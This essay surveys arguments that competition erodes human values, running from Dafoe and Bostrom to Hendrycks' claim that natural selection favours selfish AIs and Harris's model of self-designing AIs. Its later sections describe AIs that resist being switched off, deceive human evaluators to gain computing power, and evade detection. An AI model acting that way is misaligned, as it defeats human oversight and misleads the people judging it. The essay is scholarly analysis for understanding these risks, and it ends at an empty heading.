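# Value erosion through competition: how competitive pressure may select against human values

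## What value erosion is and how competition could cause it

Value erosion is the gradual loss of things people value, such as safety margins, privacy, leisure or an entire way of life, because keeping them is a competitive disadvantage. Even if nobody wants this loss, it happens when the firms, states or machines that give these things up do better than those that keep them, and the rest then either do the same or decline. The concern comes from AI governance, the study of how norms, laws and institutions shape the development and use of artificial intelligence. AI could intensify competition between companies and between states while making people less necessary for success.

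### Dafoe's argument

The term "value erosion" comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and later moved to Google DeepMind. Dafoe's published argument, a single paragraph in *AI Governance* (2020), begins with a race to build advanced AI. Companies or countries that expect the winner to take everything have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety, since caution slows them down. Dafoe then argues more generally that wherever a human value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition gives decision makers the same reason to sacrifice that value.

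The essay gives three contemporary examples of values that global economic competition could be eroding: non-monopolistic markets, privacy and relative equality. It does not argue for any of them. A later handbook chapter, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2022), adds sustainability and decentralised technological development. It also cites Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for a congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook, as some had proposed, would strengthen Chinese companies. The argument implies a trade-off between a competitive market at home and strength abroad. It is weak evidence that the trade-off is real, because any company facing a rule it dislikes has reason to cite foreign competition.

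Dafoe suggests that competition could, over the long run, spread "forms of life", including countries, companies and autonomous AIs, that lock in bad values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar outcome in 2004. Dafoe classifies the problem as a structural risk, as distinct from misuse (someone does harm with AI on purpose) and accident (someone builds it carelessly). The combustion engine is an example of structural risk. It helped cause urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and it is hard to find one person whose better behaviour would have prevented them.

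### Selection and the race to the bottom

Two processes could produce this result. One is selection, a change in a population because some of its members survive, grow or multiply more than others. For selection to erode a value, some actors must hold it and others not, and those without it must grow faster or be more likely to survive. The difference must also last, so a firm that grew by ignoring privacy must still ignore it once it is large. Finally, the process needs time, during which nobody returns resources to the actors that lose out. This can happen without any actor changing its values, because those that hold the value come to control a smaller share of resources.

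In a race to the bottom, competitors lower their own standards to keep up with rivals who have lower ones. The same firms and states may all survive but behave worse. This happens only when actors can see or guess what their rivals are doing, stand to lose something serious by falling behind, and cannot bind one another to a common standard. It can be quick, since a board can change a policy in an afternoon. Afterwards, there are still people who would have preferred to keep the old standard and might sign an agreement to restore it, whereas selection leaves fewer such people, with less power.

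In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe argued that once one group uses a technology to gain an advantage, competitive pressure eventually forces the others to adopt it or lose their resources. His main example is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa regime brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until the craft was lost, and it kept Japan largely isolated for about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan had been protected by the sea, and that a state on the steppes of Asia would have had far less freedom to fall behind.

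The historian Thomas Hughes describes a milder case. Britain long relied on local power stations, which Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy, but it moved towards a national grid around the Second World War, when the extra cost of local stations had become too high.

In both cases a society changed course under pressure and survived, but neither case shows that what it gave up was worth keeping. The end of a feudal order with samurai at the top is not an obvious loss, and most people benefit from cheaper electricity. Competition removes whatever puts a competitor at a disadvantage, good or bad, so a claim of value erosion always needs a separate argument that what was lost was valuable.

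Dafoe uses a standard model, the war of attrition, to estimate how much risk competitors will accept in a race. Two players bid up the level of risk until one concedes. Under the usual simplifying assumptions, each player gives up, in expectation, a third of the expected value of the prize. A leader who thinks victory would improve on the status quo by as much as nuclear war would worsen it should therefore be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Dafoe expects real races to go further than the model predicts, because leaders may be overconfident, may care about honour or about beating the other side for its own sake, and may be unable to see how much risk their rivals are taking.

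### A worked illustration of selection

The speed of selection depends on how much a value costs and how fast everything is growing. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Group A reinvests all its returns, which come in at a yearly rate *r*. Group B starts with 99% of all resources, spends a tenth of its returns on things it values for their own sake, and reinvests the rest. Each year A grows by a factor of 1 + *r* and B by a factor of 1 + 0.9*r*, so the ratio of A to B is multiplied by

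(1 + *r*) / (1 + 0.9*r*).

A starts with one ninety-ninth of what B has, and the ratio of A's wealth to B's grows by a factor of (1 + *r*) / (1 + 0.9*r*) each year. B's share therefore falls to half when that ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes ln 99 / ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 + 0.9*r*)] years. At *r* = 5%, roughly the return on an ordinary investment, that is about 963 years. At *r* = 100%, where A doubles every year, it is about 90.

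B's resources still grow, by 4.5% a year in the slow case and 90% a year in the fast one, but its share of all resources shrinks. That share matters for whatever the two groups contest, such as land, military strength or political influence. If B spent nothing on its values, the factor would be 1 and B would keep its 99% forever. Spending more would make its share fall much faster. If B spent half its returns, it would fall to half of all resources after about 191 years at 5% and about 16 years at 100%.

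The model also leaves out politics. B begins with nearly everything, and for most of the period it could tax A or outlaw A's way of life. The erosion happens only if B cannot or will not do so. The model keeps B's behaviour fixed as well. If B became worried, it could stop spending the tenth, but it would then keep its share and lose the value, which is again a race to the bottom.

### Why explosive growth matters

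*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to think that growth could become much faster, which could shorten the nine centuries. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably pack a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Once capable robots could build factories and more robots, human labour would no longer limit industrial growth, and output might double every few years or even months. In one of their estimates, a robot that costs $100,000, replaces a worker paid $50,000 and works around the clock returns about 200% a year after running costs, so an *r* of 100% is well within the range they consider.

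They list "new competitive pressures" among the *grand challenges* such a period would bring. They define a grand challenge as a development whose handling changes the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%, on a scale from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly morally motivated and works together for the best outcome. This bar is deliberately lower than the one for existential risk, which concerns the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. For example, a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources would count as a grand challenge. Classifying competitive pressure this way therefore implies that it is important, but not that it will probably ruin the future.

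MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that countries willing to take shortcuts on safety could grow faster than cautious ones, as could countries without environmental protections or legal protections for digital beings. If new industry makes new resources valuable, whoever is most willing to grab them gets ahead. They call this a selection effect in favour of the least conscientious actors, and the more conscientious may lower their own standards to keep up. They also describe a pressure unrelated to growth rates. A group that cares about many lives, including those of its own members, cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, so better tools for blackmail would give callous groups more power.

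Explosive growth makes all this worse. The process takes fewer years, as in the illustration. Legislatures and treaty negotiators also have less time to respond, since institutions do not speed up along with factories. And if the growth rate keeps rising, a head start grows into dominance even between actors with identical habits. In the paper's toy model, two economies follow the same accelerating curve, but one is a period ahead. The leading economy is about 20 times larger than the other at the first date considered and about 150 times larger at the next.

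But growth cannot continue forever, which limits how much selection can do through reinvestment alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output could raise energy use more than a billionfold. After a billionfold increase, which is about thirty doublings, B would still hold about 95% of all resources in the illustration with *r* at 100%. A value that reduces returns by a tenth could thus survive the whole expansion within the solar system, while one that halves them would not. For values that reduce returns only slightly, slow compounding is less of a danger than seizure, coercion and the race to the bottom.

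MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the term "value erosion" to unpublished notes Dafoe wrote in 2019, but they use it more narrowly, to mean the voluntary handover of social functions to AI. They draw on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and co-authors. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes scenarios in which AI makes human participation less and less necessary to economies, governments and cultures. People hand over influence step by step to systems more competent than they are. Together, these steps erode human control, and parts of life worth preserving could be lost as well. This doesn't require a reckless actor, as competition might bring about the automation whether or not it leaves people better off. Dafoe's term covers this case along with the others. In a 2023 paper, Dan Hendrycks extended the evolutionary reasoning to the AI systems themselves.

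### When competition rewards what people value

Competition also often promotes human values. A commenter on Dafoe's essay noted that many buyers pay extra for safe cars and baby products, so companies advertise their safety. The commenter also doubted the essay's examples, arguing that governments, which face no strong competitive pressure, have done much of the damage to privacy, and that consumers have willingly given up much of the rest of their privacy for better or cheaper services. The commenter agreed that competition would degrade AI safety, but attributed this to externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. On this view, safety would not be a big problem if advanced AI endangered only its developers and their customers.

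Another reader brought up seat belts, which took decades to become standard. The commenter replied that only 2% of Ford's customers had bought them when they were a $27 option. Competition gave people the cars they wanted. Whether that counts as erosion depends on whether one goes by the buyers' judgement at the time or a later, better-informed one.

Dafoe conceded part of the point, agreeing that competition will encourage safety if safety helps a competitor win. The safety at issue, however, was that of the developer, and perhaps the world, rather than of a customer choosing a product. Dafoe proposed treating it as a residual, the part of safety that remains neglected after setting aside everything that also improves performance. Dafoe conceded less about externalities. They make a race much worse, but a competitor can rationally accept more danger to itself alone to keep up in a more intense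 contest. Racing also creates its own externality, because whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's, so both invest more in winning than is good for them jointly.

The reply also gave a usable definition of "competitive pressure": how much an actor's chance of winning rises with a little more investment, holding the rival's investment fixed. This pressure is zero in a lottery and close to zero for an actor who is hopelessly behind or far ahead. It peaks when rivals are nearly even and effort decides the result. Competition therefore does not necessarily erode values, and a leader with a comfortable margin can act on its values with little risk to its lead.

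The argument applies only to values that remain a competitive disadvantage after counting everything buyers, workers, voters and allies give in return for them. This narrows it usefully but makes it harder to prove, because showing that people value something and that it costs money is not enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves call non-coercive competition a major force for human progress, since it drives down prices and favours true or useful ideas. They expect an open market to favour honest and reliable AI models because they assume users prefer them.

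The historical record also seems to support the objection, since two centuries of fierce economic and military rivalry have left people richer and freer. Dafoe answers that this may have happened only because industrial machinery made human labour more productive, knowledge economies rewarded educated free workers, and states drew power from citizens who supported them. By contrast, life did not obviously improve after the neolithic revolution, the shift to farming. If AI replaces human labour more than it complements it, and if governments come to need their citizens less, the pressure that favoured human welfare could weaken or reverse. The past two centuries cannot settle this conditional claim, because human labour was indispensable throughout.

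Even a value that puts its holders at a lasting disadvantage can survive if people change the rules of competition. Dafoe accepts that global institutions could in principle govern these effects, and expects great-power rivalry to be the hardest obstacle. Value erosion is gradual, so people have more time to notice and coordinate than they would in a sudden catastrophe, but it may never seem urgent enough to make them act.

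## Bostrom's case that only a world authority could stop it, and the replies

Dafoe expects great-power rivalry to make value erosion hard to govern. Nick Bostrom had already gone further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), arguing that if competition favours agents that lack what people value, only a single decision-making power over the whole world could stop those agents from taking over. Bostrom claims only that such a takeover could happen. He sees no strong evidence either way and therefore considers confidence in continued progress misplaced.

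### The two scenarios

The first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins with uploads, which are minds copied into computers. Technicians would slice and scan a frozen brain, reconstruct its network of neurons and simulate it. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Engineers learn to isolate individual mental abilities as modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload buys arithmetic from one supplier, hires a language module from another, and eventually leaves its personal decisions to an executive module that reads its goals and manages its assets. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking lose ground to more efficient rivals.

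The result could be a society with structures more intricate than anything that exists today but no conscious beings. For Bostrom, this would be a catastrophe because nobody would benefit from the society's great wealth. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since a conscious mind on silicon would matter just as much.

Whether this could happen is partly an engineering question. If, for example, a mathematics module works well only with a language module shaped to fit it, the most efficient unit might stay roughly the size of a human mind. Bostrom sees no compelling reason to count on that. Human minds may be the best design only for brains, which cannot copy their parts or send each other large amounts of data.

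In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but lose humour, love, games, art, friendship and everything else people do for its own sake. The fittest way of life might be endless drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom later calls these workers "all-work-no-play" agents and contrasts them with *eudaemonic agents*, which also remain conscious but pursue activities they value for their own sake.

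### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom argues that evolution's having produced consciousness, love and art doesn't show that it will preserve them, because the record would look encouraging even if the odds had been terrible. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before any intelligent observer appeared, the observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a history of uninterrupted progress.

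Bostrom's main argument is that humans today are in what he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium, because their desires took shape under older conditions and do not maximise reproduction under modern ones. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but hardly any men do. Couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stood still, people with a direct desire for many children, or an aversion to contraception, would probably become more common. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman.

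Rising prosperity depends on this disequilibrium, because average income grows only when the economy grows faster than the population. It also depends on humans reproducing slowly, with about one child a year and about fifteen years for each child to mature. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, as adults, and their population might double within days, faster than any economy could grow. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves often, and they would have little left for anything except work.

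Disequilibrium does not explain all seemingly useless behaviour, since people danced and joked in the Pleistocene too. A common explanation is that such behaviour is a costly signal, like the peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can grow. Bostrom doubts that the need to impress one another would preserve art and play among future agents. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads would reproduce without sex. Auditors could inspect an agent's abilities directly, much as lenders now check a borrower's bank statements and ignore his watch. Some signals also have little value in themselves. Rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

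A different hope is that competition itself favours kindness. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argues that human values came out of harsh competition, because cooperating groups beat lone individuals. Affection holds such groups together, and anger leads people to punish cheats. Millidge expects societies of AIs to develop something similar if several conditions hold: roughly equal power, gains from trade, repeated dealings, memory of who cheated, and too little computing power to work out the best moment for every betrayal. Millidge accepts that AIs might not meet these conditions. Even if they did, the argument gives more reason to expect cooperation to survive than consciousness or leisure, because an unconscious module can keep its contracts.

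### Why markets might not be enough

Eudaemonic agents could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. That judgement depends on how much the loss of those possible lives matters. Someone who mainly wants good lives to continue somewhere has less reason to fear a shrinking share.

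Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect eudaemonic lives, even though people who value such lives could spend their own money on them.

Property may be insecure. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents could rob the others in a coup, or lobby for laws that gradually transfer wealth. Even if property rights were perfectly enforced, the most efficient colonisers would be the first to reach resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space.

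Values may also drift. Eudaemonic agents would have to live forever without changing their preferences, or have descendants who share them. Otherwise, at least as many agents would have to convert to eudaemonic values as abandon them.

The remaining problem is free riding. A million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends their own money on something else.

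Bostrom qualifies the point about robbery by noting that weaker agents, unlike weaker plants, can sign treaties. A war over resources would probably not put all the eudaemonic agents on one side and all the others on the other. Advanced agents might also be able to bind themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. Some eudaemonic agents could then join the winning side on good terms and remain safe permanently.

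### Two remedies and the singleton

To keep non-eudaemonic agents from arising at all, a society would have to ban experiment and growth. Error-correcting codes could prevent almost all accidental changes when an upload copies itself, but dangerous traits could also emerge from learning, enhancement, or new combinations of modules. Prevention would also come too late, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

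Bostrom therefore prefers to change what counts as fit. Laws and institutions already help to determine who prospers. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, which would confine outsourcing to the tasks where it brings the greatest returns. The government would have to stop non-eudaemonic agents from taking over the niches eudaemonic agents live in, but it would not need to eliminate them all. Robots that own property and feel nothing might even increase the total wealth available to everyone else.

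A single country could adopt this policy, but this would lower its productivity. Rival countries that maximised output would outgrow it, so selection would resume, now between states. A country that foresaw this might abandon the policy well before any rival overtook it. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run, because it would have no outside competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that included provisions for its own enforcement.

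How strict such an authority must be depends on how much faster those who give up the protected value can grow. If they grow only slightly faster, the authority could tolerate them until they became numerous, but if they can double within days, it would need working rules from the start.

Bostrom also warns that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He separates the question of whether anyone should promote a singleton now from the question of whether only a singleton could solve the problem.

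In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that a singleton could govern distant colonies by giving every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey the basic law and to pass that desire on to its descendants. If that works, eudaemonic agents could use the same technique to preserve their own values, and value drift becomes a weaker reason for needing a singleton. A singleton could still postpone colonisation until the technique was reliable, whereas agents in a race might have to leave before then.

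### Reinvesting now and spending later

Bostrom assumes that eudaemonic agents grow more slowly because they spend resources on what they value. But they could postpone that spending. An agent that wants a galaxy full of happy people has the same reasons as its rivals to gather resources, defend itself and expand, and it can create the happy people afterwards. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012 and credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with developing it.

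In space, the handicap could be tiny. A self-replicating probe must already carry a lot of information to navigate and build copies of itself, and an instruction to create worthwhile lives at the end would add very little. If the extra load slowed the probe by one part in a billion, for example, it would fall ten light years behind over a distance of ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe also puts distant galaxies out of reach, so selection has limited time to magnify a small difference.

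Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that selection favours patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who care about government a century from now direct their political efforts towards it. Over a thousand years, influence should pass to those who cared what would happen that far ahead, whatever they wanted.

Evolution has not looked like this so far, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so the ones that succeeded had immediate drives to multiply and acquire resources. Values are also hard to pass on intact. Children differ from their parents, and a foundation has to hire new staff, whose views gradually pull it towards those of the wider population. Machines that could plan far ahead and copy their goals exactly would remove both limits. Christiano also expects people's wishes for the far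 future to be largely altruistic, but admits that the evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

Christiano later named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage if they can copy whatever their rivals do and differ only in how they eventually use their resources. Carlsmith also distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values concern. A parent who hires a security guard does not need the guard to love the child. Similarly, an upload could hire unconscious modules for all its work and spend the proceeds on conscious beings. Outsourcing would then threaten eudaemonic life only if the owner lost control or also handed over the choice of goals.

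The reply is strongest against free riding, one of Bostrom's three reasons. Not everyone has to save for the distant future, because a minority that does will grow in influence, as the group that reinvested everything did in the earlier growth example. However, patience does not guarantee goodness, since a tyrant gains as much from it as an altruist does.

Value drift is a more serious problem, because waiting gives goals more time to change. The plan succeeds only if the agents who finally spend the resources still want what the founders wanted. A commenter told Christiano that machines with stable values might arrive too late, or be too inefficient to survive among other designs. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance of handling this between 50% and 90%.

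Insecure property is an even harder problem, because the plan needs a time when it is safe to stop competing. That time never comes if an attacker can seize any galaxy whose owner has turned from weapons to happiness. Carlsmith describes "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most rivals in a wasteful race have a reason to agree to slow down, because each wants something left to use at the end. Locusts have no such reason and will burn a whole galaxy if that gets them to the next one 1% faster, so rivals who want to use the galaxy for something else fall behind. Whether the laws of physics make such waste an advantage is unknown. Carlsmith reports that some people are confident that defence will have the advantage in space, but does not share their confidence.

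Carlsmith lists further cases in which good agents could not simply copy their rivals. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, or have fragile humans to protect. They may spend more on preventing value drift, or stop to ask whether a profitable strategy causes suffering. Some values may also be easier than others to spread by persuasion.

Copying can fail even without such scruples, if one side cares more than the other about avoiding shared destruction. Suppose two rivals have equal chances of winning, and either can take a gamble with a 60% chance of outright victory and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. A rival that cares only about winning will take it, since 60% is better than 50%. The other side values its own victory at 1, its rival's at 0.7 and destruction at 0. For this side, gambling first is worth 0.6, letting the rival gamble is worth 0.42, and surrendering is worth 0.7.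 It therefore surrenders, and the side that cares less about destruction wins, even though both had the same strategies available.

The plan also does little for anyone alive while the race lasts, because agents that postpone everything they value live much like Bostrom's all-work-no-play agents.

### Assadi's three ways out

Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asks more broadly whether people will choose the future at all. In an *evolutionary future*, competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Unlike "value erosion", the term does not imply that the result is bad.

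The historical example is agriculture. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was no mistake, since nobody chose it. Competition can therefore spread a way of life that harms the people who live it. The harm need not be permanent, though, as the farmers' distant descendants became far healthier and richer.

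Modern life may hide how strong this pressure can be. Many practices that seem to hold countries back survive today, and Assadi gives heavy restrictions on nuclear power as a debatable example. Technology now changes so fast that selection has little time to spread the institutions best suited to each new technology. If progress slowed, selection could have enough time to do so.

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could in principle stop the pressure. The most obvious is a world government, which could ban practices that bring an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. It might form by agreement or by conquest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% through the industrial revolution, and a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world government that lasted a million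 years would cover only a small part of the time life on Earth has left.

Strong multilateral coordination could also stop value erosion, without a central ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, and they policed the system themselves. States have reached a comparable arrangement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Larger bargains often fail because the parties cannot bind themselves to keep them. For example, two countries may agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, but giving it 60% of the disputed resources would also put it in a stronger position to demand more.

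Technology might help enforce a treaty, for instance through money held in escrow or robots that both sides build, but it might also help cheats. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked sound but secretly gave false results. With the winning program, a country could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, and so claim credit for dismantling weapons while keeping the real ones.

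The last condition is a strong defensive advantage, which lets a group ignore its competitors without losing its independence. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. The expansion of the universe may isolate groups of galaxies in the same way in tens of billions of years. Assadi ties the plan to reinvest now and spend later to this condition, since under that plan a group competes hard until defence becomes dominant and then spends its resources on what it values.

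The disagreement with Bostrom about coordination is partly about terminology, because he already counts a sufficiently stable alliance as a singleton. The argument from defensive advantage differs in substance, since it requires no common authority. Defensive advantage would let eudaemonic agents survive by protecting what they already hold, but it would do much less to stop their share from shrinking, because faster rivals could still claim everything else.

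Assadi turns the three conditions into a minimum probability, on the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all of them fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two).

With invented values of 70%, 60% and 50%, the minimum is 21%. Assadi infers that only someone with very confident beliefs could dismiss the possibility. But the formula can give a low minimum without such confidence. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance of being met, even if the others fail, gets a minimum of 0.8%. The true probability could be much higher than the minimum, since a world government might collapse or decline to intervene. It should be lower to the extent that extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI might come first.

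Assadi shares Bostrom's worry about permanent tyranny and suspects that promoting multilateral coordination is more promising than promoting a world government. Assadi also questions how much deliberate effort can achieve. The more competition shapes history, rather than anyone's decisions, the more reason there is to worry about value erosion, but the less reason there is to think that a decision to stop it would work.

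## Whether AI systems undergo natural selection or are bred by people

The uploads in Bostrom's scenarios copy themselves, but most AI systems today spread because a company trains, sells or copies them. It is therefore less obvious that they evolve as animals do. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between militaries will still make AI systems evolve that way, and that the most successful ones will have traits that are bad for people.

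### Hendrycks' argument

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires DNA: individuals differ (variation), later ones resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds spread faster than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks thinks AI development meets all three. Armies, firms and private users want different agents, so there will be many kinds. Developers build new models from old ones, or at least reuse designs and training data that worked. Customers adopt some systems far more than others.

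The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, shows how these conditions combine. If *z* is any trait and *f* is fitness, then from one generation to the next

change in average *z* = Cov(*f* / average *f*, *z*) + average change in *z* from parent to descendant.

The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The last term, which gives more weight to parents with more descendants, covers everything that makes descendants differ from their parents, such as mutation or redesign. The equation is not specific to biology, and it holds regardless of who or what determines *f*, which is the subject of most of the later dispute.

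Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an organism's or program's own information, often to the detriment of others, whether or not there is a motive behind it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. No lion is trying to maximise its descendants, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is selfish in this sense, even if it has no concept of a human. Hendrycks also counts an AI as selfish if it helps other AIs but not people.

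Several such traits could help an AI spread. If two AIs do the same job, operators are more likely to keep the one that is too entangled in daily business to switch off. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", and will do better whenever an undetected crime gives it an advantage. An agent that merely seems useful may sell as well as one that is. Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind human cooperation would help. Returning favours makes sense only while the other side has something to offer, and people may have little to offer far more capable machines. This weakens Millidge's hope that competition will favour kindness, since AIs could be kind to one another but not to humans.

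Hendrycks argues that competition is already eroding safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Systems that learn from data or practice have largely replaced such programs because they perform better and can do more, but even their makers do not fully understand them. This is decent evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not much evidence about whether AI systems will become selfish. Hendrycks' main example of evolution in software is encouraging. Internet Explorer died out because users found it slow, unstable and insecure, and Chrome spread because they preferred it.

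Hendrycks argues that AIs undergo natural selection even though people choose which ones to build, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate. Under pressure from rivals, developers select whatever keeps them competitive, which may be far from what they would select without that pressure. On this view, breeding an AI for competitiveness is a form of natural selection, and so is nearly all commercial AI development.

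Hendrycks proposes several safeguards and expects none to be enough by itself. Developers could train AIs to weigh different moral theories against one another, add an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and inspect the systems' inner workings for hidden plans. Cooperative AIs could band together against selfish ones. Governments could approve AI systems as aviation authorities approve aircraft. Hendrycks also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which AIs spread. The most ambitious proposal, similar to Bostrom's remedy, is for companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to end the competitive pressure.

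### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, inherit much of their temperament and leave different numbers of puppies. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when nobody directs it. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks establishes selection in the broad sense but draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection.

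The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats evolution as Darwinian to varying degrees along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, small undirected changes build up in separate lines of descent. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large changes on purpose and sometimes start from scratch, and companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. Above all, people decide which systems to release, copy or discard, so GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

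The borrowing is less reassuring than the rest. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance by taking genes from other lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. An AI that could find and incorporate useful code might adapt faster for the same reason. The case against Hendrycks therefore depends mainly on human control of selection.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. The traits of a domesticated AI therefore depend on what its breeders want, and most developers, customers and regulators want AIs that do as they are told. Domestication does not make an AI safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AIs.

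Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am went bankrupt after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures and led to costly settlements. Nuclear power has one of the lowest death rates per unit of energy, even counting its accidents. But Boudry and Friederich themselves attribute the safety gains in these industries to regulation, liability law and customers who cared about safety.

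They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has many uses and its workings are hard to understand. Still, breeders can direct selection without understanding the mechanism. They shaped crops and animals long before anyone knew about DNA, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

An AI might behave well only to pass selection. Boudry and Friederich argue that such deception cannot explain where an AI's selfishness came from, because an AI with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish. For a Darwinian explanation to work, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against the trait. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

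Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if human control ended and AIs copied themselves and competed for computing power and money, selection could produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this *going feral*. Even then, they add, very intelligent AIs might direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

### A formal model

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in 2023 that people who warned of catastrophe from AI had not produced a formal model of it. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) gives a model directly relevant to the dispute about breeding. Each AI program designs possible successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power that people decide to give its descendants. Because an AI might redesign its successor completely, Harris represents evolution as movement along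 an ever-branching tree, on which no lineage returns to an earlier design.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because a program could design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and so on forever. Harris rules this out by assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. The population then concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach. If fitness is the sum of genuine usefulness and success at deceiving human evaluators, selection increases both.

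People control all reproduction here, so the AIs are fully domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but deception still spreads. A tendency to tell evaluators what they like to hear is enough to start it, even without a selfish motive, if that tendency gets an AI more computing power.

Suppose evaluators allocate computing power to AI designs in proportion to a rating, and an honest design scores 10 while an equally capable design that misleads them scores 11. If descendants resemble their parents, the misleading design grows from 1% of the population to more than half in 49 generations. If evaluators catch the deception more than one time in eleven, and give no computing power to the programs they catch, the honest design wins instead. But a subtler design that they catch only one time in twenty would still spread. Developers who punish deception can therefore reverse the trend, as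 Boudry and Friederich expect, but they also favour whatever deception they fail to detect.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would work best for abilities that are easy to score, such as writing code that runs, and much less well for kindness or restraint. The model also doesn't include AIs communicating with each other or adjusting to how people behave.

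### The 2026 exchange

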